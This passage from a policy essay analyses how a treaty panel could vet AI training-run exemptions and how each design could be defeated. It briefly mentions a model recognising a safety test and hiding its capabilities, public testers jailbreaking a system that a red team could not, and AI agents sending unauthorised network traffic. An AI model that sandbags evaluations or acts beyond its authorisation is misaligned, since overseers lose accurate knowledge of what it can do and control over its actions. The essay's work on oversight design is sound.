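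Sah and Stiglitz suggest a better second check than a random vote. They compare an organisation in which either of two reviewers can approve a project with one in which both must approve it. The two organisations differ only in what they do when the reviewers disagree. Suppose a second panel, independent of the first, also makes 10% mistakes. On average, the panels will disagree on 18% of requests, or 7.2 unsafe and 28.8 safe ones. Refusing those requests is right if 7.2*r* is more than 28.8, which means *r* must be above 4.

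If both panels must approve, they allow an average of 0.4 unsafe runs and refuse 30.4 safe ones, fewer of each than one panel followed by random refusals. These figures assume that the panels make mistakes independently. Two panels that used the same test would both fail if a model recognised the test and hid its capabilities.

### If governments know something the panel doesn't

Governments may have information that scientists cannot get from code. An intelligence service may have learned that an applicant passes its models to a hostile army, or a health ministry may know that a delayed medicine is urgently needed. Suppose such information lets governments stop three of the four unsafe runs the panel cleared, but also leads them to refuse four safe runs it cleared. Suppose it also lets them grant 12 of the 16 safe requests the panel refused, but leads them to wrongly grant three unsafe ones.

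| What governments may do | Unsafe runs allowed | Safe runs refused | Best when *r* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (final findings) | 4 | 16 | Never |
| Only refuse requests the panel cleared | 1 | 20 | Above 4 |
| Only grant requests the panel refused | 7 | 4 | Below about 1.3 |
| Both (advisory) | 4 | 8 | Between about 1.3 and 4 |

Final findings are now never the best choice. Required clearance becomes the best of the four rules at a ratio of 4 instead of 36, and it is better than a total ban up to a ratio of 140. The case for a political veto therefore depends much less on extreme estimates of the danger than it did when governments guessed.

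This assumes that governments use their information honestly. If the applicants with the most dangerous projects also have the most powerful backers, political decisions could be worse than random. A treaty could reduce this risk by letting governments give confidential evidence to the panel before it reports. The panel could then consider any intelligence findings, and a government that still wanted to overrule it would have to rely on its values or interests. Some agencies would refuse to share secrets with an international panel, though, so governments would still know some things the panel didn't.

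### Four designs and how to defeat them

Drafters have more choices than final or advisory findings. The table compares four of them when the panel cannot reach a conclusion.

| Design | If the panel is "unable to assess" a request |
|---|---|
| Refusals bind, clearances do not | No exemption |
| Experts decide only measured facts | Governments decide |
| Governments can override with a supermajority and published reasons | No exemption without an override, if the treaty treats doubt as a refusal |
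| Experts can suspend a run at once, and governments review the suspension later | The run continues, unless the treaty lets experts suspend it on suspicion |

#### Refusals bind, clearances do not

Under required clearance, any government with enough votes to block a grant could defeat a safe request for reasons unrelated to safety. Under MIRI's November draft, one vote would be enough. A government that wanted an unsafe training run to go ahead would have to influence the panel by changing its members, budget or criteria, or try to raise the compute cap so that the company no longer needed an exemption. The rules for appointing experts and changing the cap should therefore be at least as strict as the rule for granting an exemption.

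The panel could weaken this design by clearing doubtful requests because it expects governments to reject the bad ones. *Dynamic screening* (2022), a mathematical study of selection in stages, shows that adding a stage can make the outcome worse, because the earlier stages have to use a lower standard. The effect reverses when the aim is to screen out the weakest candidates rather than pick the few best. The danger is therefore greater if a treaty allows only a handful of exemptions than if it allows most requests. Publishing the panel's clearance rate would help outsiders notice a falling standard.

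#### Experts decide only measured facts

Governments would have to accept the panel's findings on a run's size, the contents of its training data and the results of security tests, but would decide everything else. This resembles the 1971 drug convention's split between science and policy, but makes fewer matters binding. This option is probably the easiest of the four for powerful states to accept, because it leaves them the judgements Finke expects them to care about.

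A government could also easily defeat it by accepting every measurement and granting the exemption anyway, citing economic need. A treaty could prevent this by attaching consequences to the facts, such as banning exemptions for any training run connected to the internet. The applicant might then meet only the letter of the test. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The first result was a correct measurement, but a panel would have been wrong to treat it as proof of safety.

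#### Override by supermajority, with published reasons

Here the panel's recommendation stands unless, for example, ten of 15 governments vote against it and explain why. This works like the seabed rule, except that a coalition could in practice get enough votes to reject a recommendation.

In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied how much agreement a committee should require when it risks both accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones. The committee formula in their 1985 article can be applied to the 52 requests the panel refused in the first example. Suppose each of 15 governments would vote to grant a safe request 60% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time, independently of the others. If a simple majority could override a refusal, the governments would grant about 13 of the 16 safe requests but also 8 unsafe ones. If an override required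 ten votes, they would grant about 6 safe requests and 1 unsafe one. Allowing a ten-vote override is better than allowing none if the harm ratio is below about 5. A simple majority is better still only if the ratio is below about 1. A treaty concerned with catastrophe should therefore make it much harder to override a refusal than a clearance.

Real governments do not vote independently, and a large state could defeat the rule by getting its allies to vote with it. Even a requirement for consensus did not stop the New Delhi override on methyl bromide, because no government was willing to block it. On a council of two, a supermajority means that both must agree, so the United States and China could trade overrides. Publishing their reasons would make such a trade more embarrassing, unless they claimed the reasons were secret. The American board for nuclear weapons facilities has a milder power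 of this kind, since the Department of Energy must respond to its recommendations but may reject them.

#### Immediate suspension with later political review

Experts are most useful after training has started, because they can then test a real model. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that could be appealed quickly and that only an independent body could extend. In a treaty, governments could decide whether to extend it. The experts could act on weaker evidence than they would need for a permanent ban, because a mistaken suspension usually wastes time and money, while a mistaken decision to continue may be irreversible.

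The company could make this design fail by hiding the evidence, or by finishing the training run before anyone understood the evidence. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A 30-day training run would have ended by then. The experts could also make the design fail by hesitating. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that supervisors record decisions *not* to act, and that someone review them.

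If a suspension expires when governments fail to agree at the review, the company's government can end the suspension just by delaying the vote. A rival government could use the same delay to keep a safe project shut if the suspension instead continues. *Safety Features* would require a supermajority of its expert Board for serious and potentially irreversible steps, such as resuming training after a pause. A rule that keeps a suspension in force until enough governments agree to lift it would follow the same logic. A rival could still abuse that rule, but the company could ask the experts to withdraw the suspension once it had fixed the problem.

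Drafters could combine this design with required clearance, so that experts could refuse a run before it began and suspend it after it started. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), research on organisations has found that mixed structures can achieve a balance of errors that simple ones can't, but they require consulting more people. For AI, the extra people would have to be specialists who understand advanced models and don't work for the companies that build them, and few such specialists exist.
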